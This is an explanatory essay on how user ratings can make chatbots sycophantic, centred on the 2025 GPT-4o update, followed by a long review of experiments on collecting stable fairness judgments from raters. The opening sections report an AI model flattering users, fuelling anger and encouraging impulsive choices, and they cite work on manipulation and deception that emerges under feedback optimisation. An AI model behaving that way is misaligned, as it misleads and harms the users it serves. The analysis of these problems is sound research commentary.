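On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

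User ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence that the model was good, because a more flattering model would have earned it too.

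In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could help if it means asking people about the advice after they have acted on it. Counting how often they come back probably wouldn't help, since participants in all three conflict experiments said they were more likely to return to the source that had flattered them.

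### Do the ratings cause the behaviour?

The experiments show that people rate replies more highly when those replies take their side. The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots are sycophantic because they are trained on such ratings.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy in several AI assistants trained on human feedback, and attributed it partly to people preferring sycophantic replies. Its central result, as summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), is that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose in one widely used set of preference data.

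Even a slight preference could matter, because training can enlarge it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this formally, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over an otherwise equal critical one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering reply then scores about 0.2 higher. If β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, then at the theoretical optimum training multiplies the odds of writing the flattering reply by

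exp(score difference / β)

With β at 0.1, this is exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that first wrote each reply equally often would end up flattering the user 88% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and other reward signals can discourage flattery, as OpenAI's main signal apparently did before the update.

In the real preference data examined in *ELEPHANT*, 38% of preferred replies to requests for advice were validating, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at whether the user deserved agreement. They graded replies in three datasets, then took how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers imagine that they wrote the request.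 It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries.

The datasets differed much more when the user had made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, and the paid workers in HH-RLHF favoured it by 3.4. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. We would expect this pattern if people reward flattery of themselves more readily than flattery of strangers. But the datasets also differ in their questions, replies and instructions to raters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a stake in the answer.

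Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, provide the main evidence against the causal claim. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. For example, social sycophancy in the Tülu 3 model rose from 47.5% to 74.5% when the model learned to follow instructions by copying example answers. It then fell to 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

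This result suggests that preference data did not cause most of the sycophancy in those models, but it doesn't rule out users' ratings of their own disputes as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and did not test a thumbs-up signal from a live product. Larger models that had already gone through preference training also wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have inherited a bias that began with human ratings.

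*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) comes closer to the thumbs-up case. Its experiments repeatedly trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the paper attributes the manipulation that can emerge to flaws in the feedback. But the users were simulated. The GPT-4o update involved real users, but OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. A better test would train the same model twice, once with real users' ratings of answers about their own disputes and once without. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to treat these ratings as a likely contributor to sycophancy and a poor way to detect it.

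### Using, excluding or supplementing the ratings

A developer could keep every rating, since ratings cost almost nothing to collect and the tailor knows better than anyone whether the chatbot misunderstood his story. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the tailor's thumbs-down looks the same whether the reply got the facts wrong or correctly told him that he shouldn't have shouted.

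Excluding ratings of disputes would stop the developer from rewarding flattery in those conversations, but someone has to identify the disputes first. A user who wants help polishing an angry email may be in a dispute without asking who was right. Exclusion also discards reports of real mistakes. And if Yang and colleagues' findings hold for larger models, a chatbot could be sycophantic without being trained on any thumbs-up ratings, so the developer would still need to test how it responds to each side of the same conflict.

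The third option is to ask someone uninvolved whether the reply's verdict follows from what the user described. If users rate 2,000 conversations about disputes each week and each takes five minutes to read, judging every conversation once takes about 167 hours a week. Users should have to agree to this review, because strangers would read some very private conversations. The reviewer still hears only one side, and applies the moral standards of their own community, as Reddit's voters do.

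It is probably best to combine ratings from users and uninvolved reviewers. The reviewers could judge the verdicts in a sample of disputes, and users' ratings could help to choose between replies that reached the same verdict. Users then couldn't prefer a reply simply because it approved of them and the other criticized them, though they might still prefer an effusive reply to a restrained one. Sorting replies by verdict could be partly automatic, since Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o reliably told explicit approval from explicit disapproval. It was much less reliable at telling implied approval from neutrality, so people would have to check the replies that took no open position.

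## Hiding the rater's position, informing raters and letting them discuss

Besides recruiting uninvolved people to keep self-interest out of fairness judgments, a developer can have raters choose a rule before they know how it will affect them, teach them what the rule does, or let them discuss it. Any of these may change raters' answers without making them more stable. Suppose a training session raises the share of raters who would split the loan from 60% to 80%, but a month later the share is back at 60%. A reward model trained on answers collected right after the session would learn a view that some of the raters no longer hold.

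### Choosing before knowing who benefits

Under a veil of ignorance, people choose a rule without knowing which position they will hold under it. The philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous in 1971 as a way to work out the principles of a just society. If the tailor had to pick a lending rule before learning whether he would be the tailor or the baker, he couldn't pick the split just because it would bring him $4,000.

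Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this in five online experiments with 2,508 people in Britain. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money. The four fields held different numbers of trees, so some positions were much better than others. Each participant chose which of two principles an AI assistant would follow when adding to the harvest. The first was to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the fields that already had the most. The second was to collect trees for the players who started with the greatest disadvantage.

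Participants in the control group knew their field before they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterwards. All expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest. The other three players were bots, though only participants in the fourth study knew that.

The table gives the effect of the veil as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Choosing to help the worst-off | Repeating a choice that had become costly |
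|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written principles and bar charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 (2.3 to 34.0) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 (1.9 to 7.7) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.1 to 10.5) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | No significant effect |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect | No significant effect |

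An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the veil made no difference, and a ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72% to 28%. The two large studies give the best estimates, which are much smaller than the first result.

In the fifth study, participants still saw bar charts of who would get what, but the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the written descriptions. The veil had no significant effect on their choices. This study was about as big as the first and fourth, which did find effects, so its size alone doesn't obviously explain the result. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people reason less about morality when they don't see the principles in words. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have been persuasive in itself. Either way, a developer can't assume that hiding people's positions will work regardless of how the options are presented.

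In the fourth study, people behind the veil still favoured the worst-off when they knew the other players were bots, so concern for others may not have been their motive. They could have been protecting themselves in case they were given a bad field. Weidinger and colleagues argue against this explanation because, in the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentioning fairness accounted for 51.2%. But participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair. The second figure may therefore partly measure how people describe the choice rather than what led to it.

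### Did people keep their choices?

After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. For some participants, the principle that had helped them would now leave them out. In the second study, some who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off now had a good field and stood to gain from the other principle. Of these, 66% chose to help the worst-off again, compared with 30% in the control group.

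The veil didn't make the choice of the largest total harvest more durable. Among people who had first made that choice and then landed in a poor field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept it. The decision to help the worst-off did last, and it lasted best among people who had explained it in terms of fairness.

Even the gap between 66% and 30% may not mean that the veil strengthened anyone's commitment. Suppose 100 people have poor fields, and 30 of them believe in helping the worst-off while 70 want the bigger bonus. If they know their fields, all 100 choose to help the worst-off, but only the 30 believers repeat that choice when they move to good fields. If the same people choose behind a veil, the 70 can't tell which choice will pay more, so suppose they choose at random. About 65 people then choose to help the worst-off, and the 30 believers make up 46% of them.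 The choice looks more durable because fewer self-interested people made it, although nobody's values have changed.

This filtering is still useful to a developer because a choice made behind the veil better predicts what the person will say from another position. But it is not evidence that the person will say the same thing next week. The second choice came minutes after the first, in a session that took about 11 minutes in most of the studies. The extra round was hypothetical, so nobody would have lost money by sticking to a principle. Participants had also just written down why they made their first choice, which could have made it awkward to change. In the third study, the researchers had to leave 421 people out of this analysis because their harvests did not match their positions, for example when someone with a good field collected the fewest trees.

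### Does the veil favour one theory of justice?

If a procedure always produced the answer its inventor wanted, using it to collect data would amount to choosing the answer in advance. Rawls expected people behind the veil to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar thought experiment earlier, expected them to maximise the group's total welfare. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, took the disagreement as a sign that one person's introspection can't settle what a group would agree on, so they brought students into a laboratory to find out.

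*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Students in groups of five first studied four principles for distributing income: raise the lowest income as far as possible, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. They ranked the principles, then practised by picking one and drawing an income class at random. They received real money in proportion to the resulting income and saw what they would have earned under the other principles. Each group then had to agree unanimously on a principle that would determine larger payments. If it failed to agree, a random draw decided.

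Of the 34 groups, 23 chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. One chose Rawls's principle, one chose Harsanyi's, two chose to limit the gap, and seven did not agree on one.

This is good evidence that the veil doesn't lead everyone to choose Rawls's principle. It also shows how much people's choices depend on the options they are given. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and neither was the compromise most student groups preferred. Some of the people who chose to help the worst-off might have chosen a guaranteed minimum if it had been offered. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles. They also cite Huang, Greene and Bazerman, who concluded from other dilemmas that reasoning behind a veil favours the greater good.

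Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, found that people can become less selfish and agree less at the same time. In his experiment, one player made 36 choices that affected another player's income. In each, the player could take the option that paid them most, or give up 10 tokens to increase or reduce what the other received. Before learning their role, some participants said what they thought was morally right. They were then willing to sacrifice 92% more money than participants who had not been asked, but their choices were 33% more polarised. Of those making the choices, 47% said it was right to favour the largest total, 18% the worst-off and 18% equality, while 14% said it was right to be selfish.

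Once these players knew their roles and real money was involved, they became more selfish but kept their general moral orientation. This is some evidence that moral views are stable, though again only within an experiment. Kurschilgen compared people who stated a moral view behind the veil with people who stated none, so the effect could come from being asked about morality rather than from the veil. Either way, it would be a mistake to expect raters to agree once self-interest is removed. The developer may only see a real disagreement more clearly.

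A deeper objection is that the veil hides information essential to some theories of justice. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that fairness depends on how people got what they have. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that people who approve of redistribution before they know their place may resent it later, when they feel they have earned their income and see the tax bill. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore separate the question of which rule a group chooses from whether the group will keep accepting it.

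The tree game couldn't test this objection because the computer assigned the fields at random, so nobody had earned a good one. The baker has repaid 90% of past loans, perhaps through years of careful saving. If raters behind a veil treat her record as luck, they reject her strongest argument. One remedy is to include rules that reward past conduct among the options and to tell raters how each person came to be in their position.

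### What to hide from a rater

A real veil requires people to be uncertain about their own position. A lender could ask applicants which rule it should follow before it decides on their loans, as the researchers did with the fields. Even then, someone who has repaid only 60% of past loans can guess which rule would suit him. The tree experiments didn't test whether it works to ask the tailor, after his refusal, to imagine that he doesn't know the result. The method is also better suited to choosing general principles than to comparing two chatbot answers about a user's own quarrel, because the user can hardly forget which side they were on.

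Developers can also hide details of the case from raters. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) compares the veil of ignorance with familiar forms of deliberate ignorance, such as orchestra auditions held behind a screen. Which details to hide depends on the question. American courts, for example, usually keep a defendant's criminal record from influencing the verdict but use it in sentencing. A rater who judges a loan probably doesn't need the applicants' names, but does need their repayment records.

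Removing a detail such as a person's race doesn't always remove its influence, because a postcode can reveal it. Removing a detail can also make a decision less fair. Hertwig and colleagues note that women reoffend less than men with similar histories, so a risk score that ignores gender tends to exaggerate the risk that women pose. A rater who can't see gender couldn't notice this error.

### Do raters understand the rules?

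A developer who asks the public to choose a fairness criterion needs people to understand the options. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested this understanding with an online survey of 349 Americans. Each participant read about a hiring manager who had to follow one rule, such as giving job offers to men and women in proportion to the number who applied. They then answered questions about what the rule implied, such as whether it would always let the manager hire only the most qualified applicants.

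The average score was only 53%. Most of the questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no, and someone guessing would get about half of those right. People had the most trouble with a rule that equalised the share of qualified men and qualified women who were turned down. Several wrote that they couldn't see why a manager would reject qualified applicants at all. People with a university degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who hadn't finished high school.

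The comparison between rules is rough. Answers to the original nine questions were not consistent enough to form a single score, so Saha and colleagues dropped the questions that worked badly for each rule, which left only four in the score for the hardest rule.

In this survey, people's confidence did not predict how well they understood a rule. People who understood a rule showed a weak tendency to reject it, so it is risky to treat a lack of complaints as approval. A rule could look popular partly because raters have not noticed what it does.

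Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard with explanations, examples and graphs of four fairness measures for a system that recommends job vacancies. They tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers before and after they used it. Most of the test required written answers, so guessing was less of a problem. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. The gain was statistically significant, but after an average of about 17 minutes on the tasks, most people still understood less than half of the material.

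Participants' sense of how well they understood the tool was strongly associated with their prior familiarity with fairness measures, but only weakly with their test scores. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Recruiting people with relevant jobs, or asking raters whether they followed the explanation, is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

Still, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that the system treated worst, and test scores did not predict who would get it right. The dashboard displayed the answer, so people could find it without knowing what the measures meant. This suggests that developers should match the task to the rater's understanding. Someone who can't explain a measure may be able to point out who loses from a decision, but a developer shouldn't ask them to trade one measure against another.

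Even specialists can easily confuse these measures. Verheyden and colleagues define the "impact ratio" as one group's rate of recommendations divided by the most favoured group's rate, and treat values below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. By this definition, a higher ratio is fairer, yet they give the belief that a high ratio indicates a fair algorithm as an example of a misunderstanding.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension checks before people debate fairness in a group, and giving more weight to those who understand. The checks are a good idea. For the lender, a check might ask whether it can approve equal shares of applicants from two towns and also approve everyone who would repay, when more people in one town would repay. The weighting is harder to defend because education predicts comprehension, so less educated people, who may be most exposed to the system's mistakes,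 would have less influence. It seems better to explain again after a wrong answer, and to discard a judgment only if the person still can't say what they are judging.

Better explanations also won't help if none of the options expresses what the rater cares about. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of 26 people without AI expertise, participants wanted fairness measures tailored to their own expectations. A comprehension test can't detect when someone understands all the options but wouldn't choose any of them.

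### Guidance that changes the choice

Guidance can also tell people what to consider when they choose a rule, instead of explaining what a rule does. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested this kind of guidance with 109 science and engineering students in Zurich. The students read about an employment agency that used an algorithm to decide which unemployed people got job coaching. In the example, 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black job seekers got coaching. The students chose one of four criteria for comparing the two groups.

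Half of them saw only the criteria. The others first answered two questions. The first was whether coaching benefits everyone who gets it, only those who then find a job, or everyone about whom the algorithm was right. The second, about deservedness, was whether the comparison should include all job seekers or only those whom coaching would help find a job, since coaching anyone else could waste money. The two answers together determined the criterion.

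The paper's counts give the following results. The last column shows what would happen if students answered the guiding questions at random.

| Compare the two groups by | Without guidance (54) | With guidance (55) | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions | 35% | 11% | 17% |
| Share who get coaching | 26% | 15% | 17% |
| Share who get coaching, among those it would help into work | 31% | 56% | 50% |
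| Share who get coaching and then find work | 7% | 18% | 17% |

The guidance clearly changed the choices. Kandul and colleagues take this as a sign that it helped people make more informed decisions, and emphasise the rise in the last row, which they consider the best match for a comparison of benefits. But the guided choices closely resemble random answers, and a statistical test found no significant difference. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to the third criterion, so it would have become the most popular even if people had answered at random. The rise in the last row is also less certain than they suggest. They report a z-score of 3.28, well above the usual threshold of about 2, but the z-score calculated from their counts is about 1.7.

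The students may have had firm views that happened to be evenly spread. Telling that apart from random clicking would require asking the same students again, but the experiment had only one session.

Guidance did not significantly change how fair the students thought the agency's decisions were. Their ratings depended more on the size of the gap between Black and white job seekers under the criterion they had chosen. Students who compared correct predictions saw a gap of 5 percentage points and gave an average fairness rating of 4.2 out of 7. Those who compared the shares who got coaching and then found work saw a gap of 23 points and gave an average of 2.5. The students chose their own criteria, so other differences between the students may have contributed. But guidance could plausibly affect judgments indirectly, by steering people towards a measure that makes the same decisions look better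 or worse.

Kandul and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use guidance to manipulate people. A developer can check for this before collecting any data by counting how many paths lead to each answer. Giving different raters different guidance would also help. If their choices follow the guidance, the data reflect the instructions more than the raters' own judgments.

### Talking until everyone agrees

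Discussion might do better than written guidance, because people can question each other's reasons. In *EARN Fairness* (short for explain, ask, review and negotiate), Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) designed a discussion procedure and tried it with 18 people who had no background in AI. Each participant first spent an hour one-on-one with a researcher, using an interactive tool that explained eight fairness measures by applying them to a model that rated people's credit as good or bad. They ranked their three favourite measures, said how much unfairness they would tolerate, and gave their reasons. Later they met in teams for an hour to review the measures and try to agree on which to use.

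Before the meetings, seven people put conditional statistical parity first. This measure compares approval rates between groups, such as men and women, but only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same type of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, under which a decision shouldn't change if the applicant's gender or age were different and everything else stayed the same. Five chose consistency, which requires similar people to get the same result. Two people named a tie for first place. Nobody put equal approval rates first, although researchers use that measure most.

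The teams negotiated differently:

- One team voted to narrow the list, then split three against three. Its members agreed to use conditional statistical parity first, and to check counterfactual fairness if an individual complained.
- Another team insisted on unanimity. Everyone explained their favourites, and then everyone kept them. They escaped the deadlock by combining conditional statistical parity with both of the measures for individuals.
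- The last team held a debate, which a few members dominated. It chose counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All three teams reached an agreement without help from the researchers, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a group to settle on a policy. It is weaker evidence that the participants' views converged. Luo and colleagues had deliberately spread people with similar preferences across the teams, so each team started with a similar mix of views from which to build a compromise. The compromises also gave most people something they already wanted, so a member could agree to a package that included their favourite option without changing their mind.

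One team kept its original choices, which is weak evidence that people's preferences were steady between the two sessions. But its members stated their choices in front of each other and may not have wanted to back down. Luo and colleagues do not report asking anyone privately for a new ranking after the meeting, so we don't know whether the discussions changed what individuals thought.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's procedure was better in this respect, because the students ranked the principles on their own several times, including after the group's decision. Groups also confirmed their agreement in a secret ballot, which gave reluctant members a chance to object. But the last ranking came straight after the discussion, so it could capture only immediate change.

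Chatbots could replace human groups and deliberate overnight at little cost, but their conclusions can depend on how they are set up. Deck and colleagues repeated the student experiment with groups of AI agents, and 29 of 33 groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. The students had also favoured this option, but with more disagreement. When the agents received their descriptions in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four of 34 in English. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, compared with four of 33 with American models. A developer who ran only one version could mistake an effect of the setup for a consensus.

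### Testing whether a change lasts

None of these experiments provides evidence that preparation makes fairness judgments stable over weeks or months. The veil experiments come closest because they asked people to choose again from a new position, but only within minutes. The tests of explanations and ethical guidance found immediate changes in scores or choices, and the *EARN Fairness* meetings produced agreement.

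A better study would ask each person privately before the preparation, immediately afterwards, and again some weeks later. It would also need a comparison group who answered at the same times without preparation, since people change some of their answers anyway. It should track individuals as well as totals. For example, 60 of 100 raters could prefer the split both before a discussion and a month after it, even though 40 had changed their answers, with 20 switching to the baker and 20 others to the tailor's side.

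Until studies like this exist, a developer can still use these methods for what they achieve. Choosing behind a veil is a reasonable way to set a general rule when the people choosing will live under it. Comprehension checks are worth the few minutes they take, whatever their effect on stability. Discussion is suitable when a group needs a policy its members can accept, but the agreed rule should be recorded as one group decision, because recording it as 18 separate votes would make a compromise look like a shared conviction. The developer should also keep everyone's earlier private answers and note what each person read or heard before giving the later ones, so that the preparation doesn't become hidden context.

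## Describing the case: stakes, background facts, wording and display

Even a well-prepared rater knows only what someone chose to write about the case. So far, raters have read that the baker repaid 90% of past loans and the tailor 60%, which makes the baker look one and a half times as reliable. The case writer could just as truthfully say that the baker failed to repay 10% and the tailor 40%, which makes the tailor look four times as risky. The tailor gets $4,000 if a rater divides the $10,000 in proportion to the repayment rates, but $2,000 if the rater divides it in inverse proportion to the default rates.

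This would be a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. Judgments also change when the facts change, and often they should. A developer wants the reward model to learn that a decision about someone's home calls for more care than one about a holiday, but not that fairness depends on which percentage the author printed.

### Reasons and artefacts

We can tell a reason from an artefact of the description by imagining that the rater sees both versions of a case side by side. If the rater would give different answers and defend the difference, the change between the versions is a reason, and the training data should preserve its effect. If the rater would call the difference a mistake and revise one answer, the change is an artefact. Higher stakes may well be a reason, since someone who lets software choose which passengers get better seats, but objects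 when it chooses which employees go on probation, can explain why. A bar chart is probably an artefact, since it is hard to imagine anyone defending a smaller loan for the tailor because his record appeared in one.

People who have already given two different answers may invent a justification rather than admit they were inconsistent, so it is safer to show both versions of the case to raters who have judged neither and ask whether both should get the same answer. People may also sincerely defend a prejudice, such as trusting the baker less after learning where she was born. The test can show that a difference reflects the rater's own view, but not that the view is a good one.

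Sometimes the test gives no clear answer. An insurer can charge risky drivers extra or offer careful drivers a discount, with prices set so that everyone pays the same either way. Some raters will see these as the same policy, while others will say that a surcharge implies wrongdoing. Raters who split like this disagree about what matters, and the developer can't settle that by choosing the neater wording. None of the experiments below asked people to reconcile two versions, so deciding which findings would pass the test involves some guesswork.

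### Higher stakes

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked people which of three algorithms was morally the most desirable.

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% |

In one pair of cases, the algorithm predicted either the risk of skin cancer or the severity of flu symptoms. In the other, judges used it to decide how long a defendant would spend in prison or to set bail. In both pairs, people gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were higher.

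This shift is easy to defend. The third algorithm treats women and men equally, but it makes three more mistakes than the first for every hundred women and thirteen more for every hundred men. Accepting those extra mistakes for the sake of equality may be tolerable if a mistake means a needless trip to the doctor with flu, but it is harder to justify if a mistake means a missed cancer, which can be fatal.

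The size of the effect is much less certain. Srivastava and colleagues show the votes only in charts, without a statistical test, and their cases differed in more than stakes. Doctors used the cancer predictions, whereas patients used the flu predictions themselves. The prison algorithm predicted future crime, and the bail algorithm predicted whether the defendant would turn up in court. Participants also read that a wrong prediction in the prison case could leave someone free to commit a serious crime, while the only harm described in the bail case was a defendant needlessly paying $2,000. Some people may have wanted accuracy in the prison case to protect victims, and the bail case mentioned none.

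In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) first asked 199 Americans to judge the stakes of 18 possible uses of AI. The main study used eight of these. Each of its 358 participants read about one use and rated four statements, such as "I think the AI will make fair decisions", on a scale from −3 to 3. In the table, a stakes score of 0 is the average for all 18 uses.

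| Use of AI | Stakes score | Reward or punishment | Mean fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours | 1.61 | Reward | 0.12 |
| Putting employees on probation | 0.72 | Punishment | −0.38 |
| Choosing whom to audit for tax | 0.44 | Punishment | 0.19 |
| Offering preventive health care | 0.42 | Reward | 0.26 |
| Rebooking passengers from a full flight | −0.27 | Punishment | 0.83 |
| Removing fake reviews | −1.26 | Punishment | 0.55 |
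| Giving early access to a shopping app | −1.58 | Reward | 0.78 |
| Upgrading airline seats | −1.94 | Reward | 1.01 |

The four high-stakes uses had an average fairness rating of 0.05, and the four low-stakes uses averaged 0.79. Every low-stakes use scored higher than every high-stakes one, so the gap doesn't depend on a single odd case. But stakes can't be the whole explanation, because tumour detection had by far the highest stakes and people still rated it half a point fairer than the probation system. They may have objected to employers monitoring staff, whatever the consequences, or liked that doctors could override the tumour software.

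The same table shows how easily one case can create an apparent pattern. The uses that punish people averaged 0.30 and those that reward them 0.55, a statistically significant difference. Without the probation system, the punishments averaged 0.52 and the difference almost disappears. The gap between high and low stakes remains when that system is excluded, with high-stakes uses averaging 0.19 and low-stakes uses 0.79.

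### A home loan and a holiday loan

A better experiment would change only the stakes. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) came close. Its 267 participants read about Kim, who had applied to a bank for a loan, either to buy a house or to go on holiday. In both versions, the bank asked for the same ten pieces of information, including income, credit score and number of dependents, and its algorithm refused the loan. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that the stakes influenced how fair participants considered the procedure or the information Kim received.

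Their planned tests covered only whether stakes altered the effects of explaining the refusal, having an employee check uncertain cases, and letting Kim appeal. Stakes made no detectable difference to any of these effects, and for each one the data were about seven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. For example, being able to appeal made the procedure seem fairer whichever loan Kim wanted. This is good evidence that advice about explanations and appeals carries over from one loan to another, but weaker evidence that stakes don't matter at all.

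In a further, unplanned analysis, stakes had a large effect on one of the seven questions about procedure. People thought the bank's ten pieces of information were a less adequate basis for deciding on a holiday loan than on a home loan. Averaging the seven questions can easily hide such an effect, because a change of 1.4 points on one question moves the average by only 0.2. The two loans were also closer in stakes than the researchers might have liked. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the stakes at 1.70 for the home loan and 0.38 for the holiday loan, so even the holiday loan was above the midpoint.

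The effect on that one question would probably pass the test. A bank has an obvious reason to ask about dependents before making a loan that lasts decades, and less reason before lending for a week's vacation. Stakes may therefore change which facts people consider relevant, even when the overall rating barely changes.

Together, these studies make it likely that people judge AI more strictly when its decisions could change someone's life. They don't show that stakes caused the 0.74-point gap between the two groups of tasks, because nobody has separated the effect of stakes from the effect of changing the setting from airports to hospitals.

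### Facts about past injustice

Whoever writes a case must also decide how much history to include. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this choice on 716 Americans in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*. All of them read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications. About half first read two paragraphs explaining that American employers had long discriminated against Black applicants and still did.

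On average, the history made no difference to the ratings, which were low in every version. But it had opposite effects on White participants and everyone else. These are the fitted ratings of how fair the algorithm's scores were, from −3 to 3:

| Participants | Without the history | With the history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (372) | −1.32 | −1.59 | −0.27 |
| All others (344) | −1.56 | −1.17 | +0.39 |

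Ratings of the algorithm's procedure, respect for applicants and trustworthiness diverged in the same way. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice may make even a discriminatory algorithm look more objective by comparison. If so, both reactions could pass the test, because one person could say that the algorithm continues an old wrong and another that it is no worse than the managers it replaces.

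The result for White participants is less certain than it looks in the table. Those who read the history also described themselves as about 0.3 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than those who did not. Random assignment probably produced this difference by chance, but more liberal people may judge a discriminatory algorithm more harshly whether or not they read the history. The researchers don't expect the imbalance to have affected their findings, because in a separate analysis political leaning did not explain the differences between racial groups. The second group is also very mixed, with only 127 Black participants out of 344 and nearly as many Asian participants.

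If the estimates are right, the effect of adding history depends on the panel's racial makeup. Adding it would lower the average rating by about 0.14 points if 80% of raters were White, and raise it by about 0.26 points if 20% were. A developer who tested the paragraphs on an evenly mixed panel would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, the same team found that telling people about a field's long history of injustice did not significantly affect their ratings of any type of algorithm tested. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment on hiring and one on bail, with 1,193 Americans in total, and only some participants first read about this history. The algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged groups,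 or treated everyone alike, and a comparison group read nothing about whom it favoured.

The studies' results may differ for several reasons. The second study's main tests of the history did not separate White participants from others, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out again. In the hiring experiment, the people who read the history also joined a week later than the others. The text also didn't name the marginalised groups. When Lima and colleagues asked, about 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities, but only 23% mentioned women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. Race and income came up more often in the bail experiment, and gender and sexual orientation more often in the hiring experiment, so participants who read the same text were in effect judging different algorithms.

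Participants' views on favouring marginalised groups also depended on the setting. In hiring, more liberal participants were more likely to trust and support an algorithm that did this. In bail decisions, participants divided more clearly by race than by politics, and non-White participants thought such an algorithm was fairer than White participants did. Nearly everyone preferred equal treatment to favouring the privileged. A developer could therefore collect stable, sincere judgments about hiring and still be wrong about how the same people would divide over bail.

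### Facts about why groups differ

Suppose the chatbot's software predicts repayment less accurately for applicants from the south of town than for those from the north. Whether this seems unfair may depend on why it happens. Tong, Jung and colleagues studied a similar question in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), using a system for detecting cancer in two groups, called Race A and Race B. They were interested in base rates (how common the disease is in each group) but worried that these would confuse people, so they instead gave participants the accuracy of models trained on each group separately.

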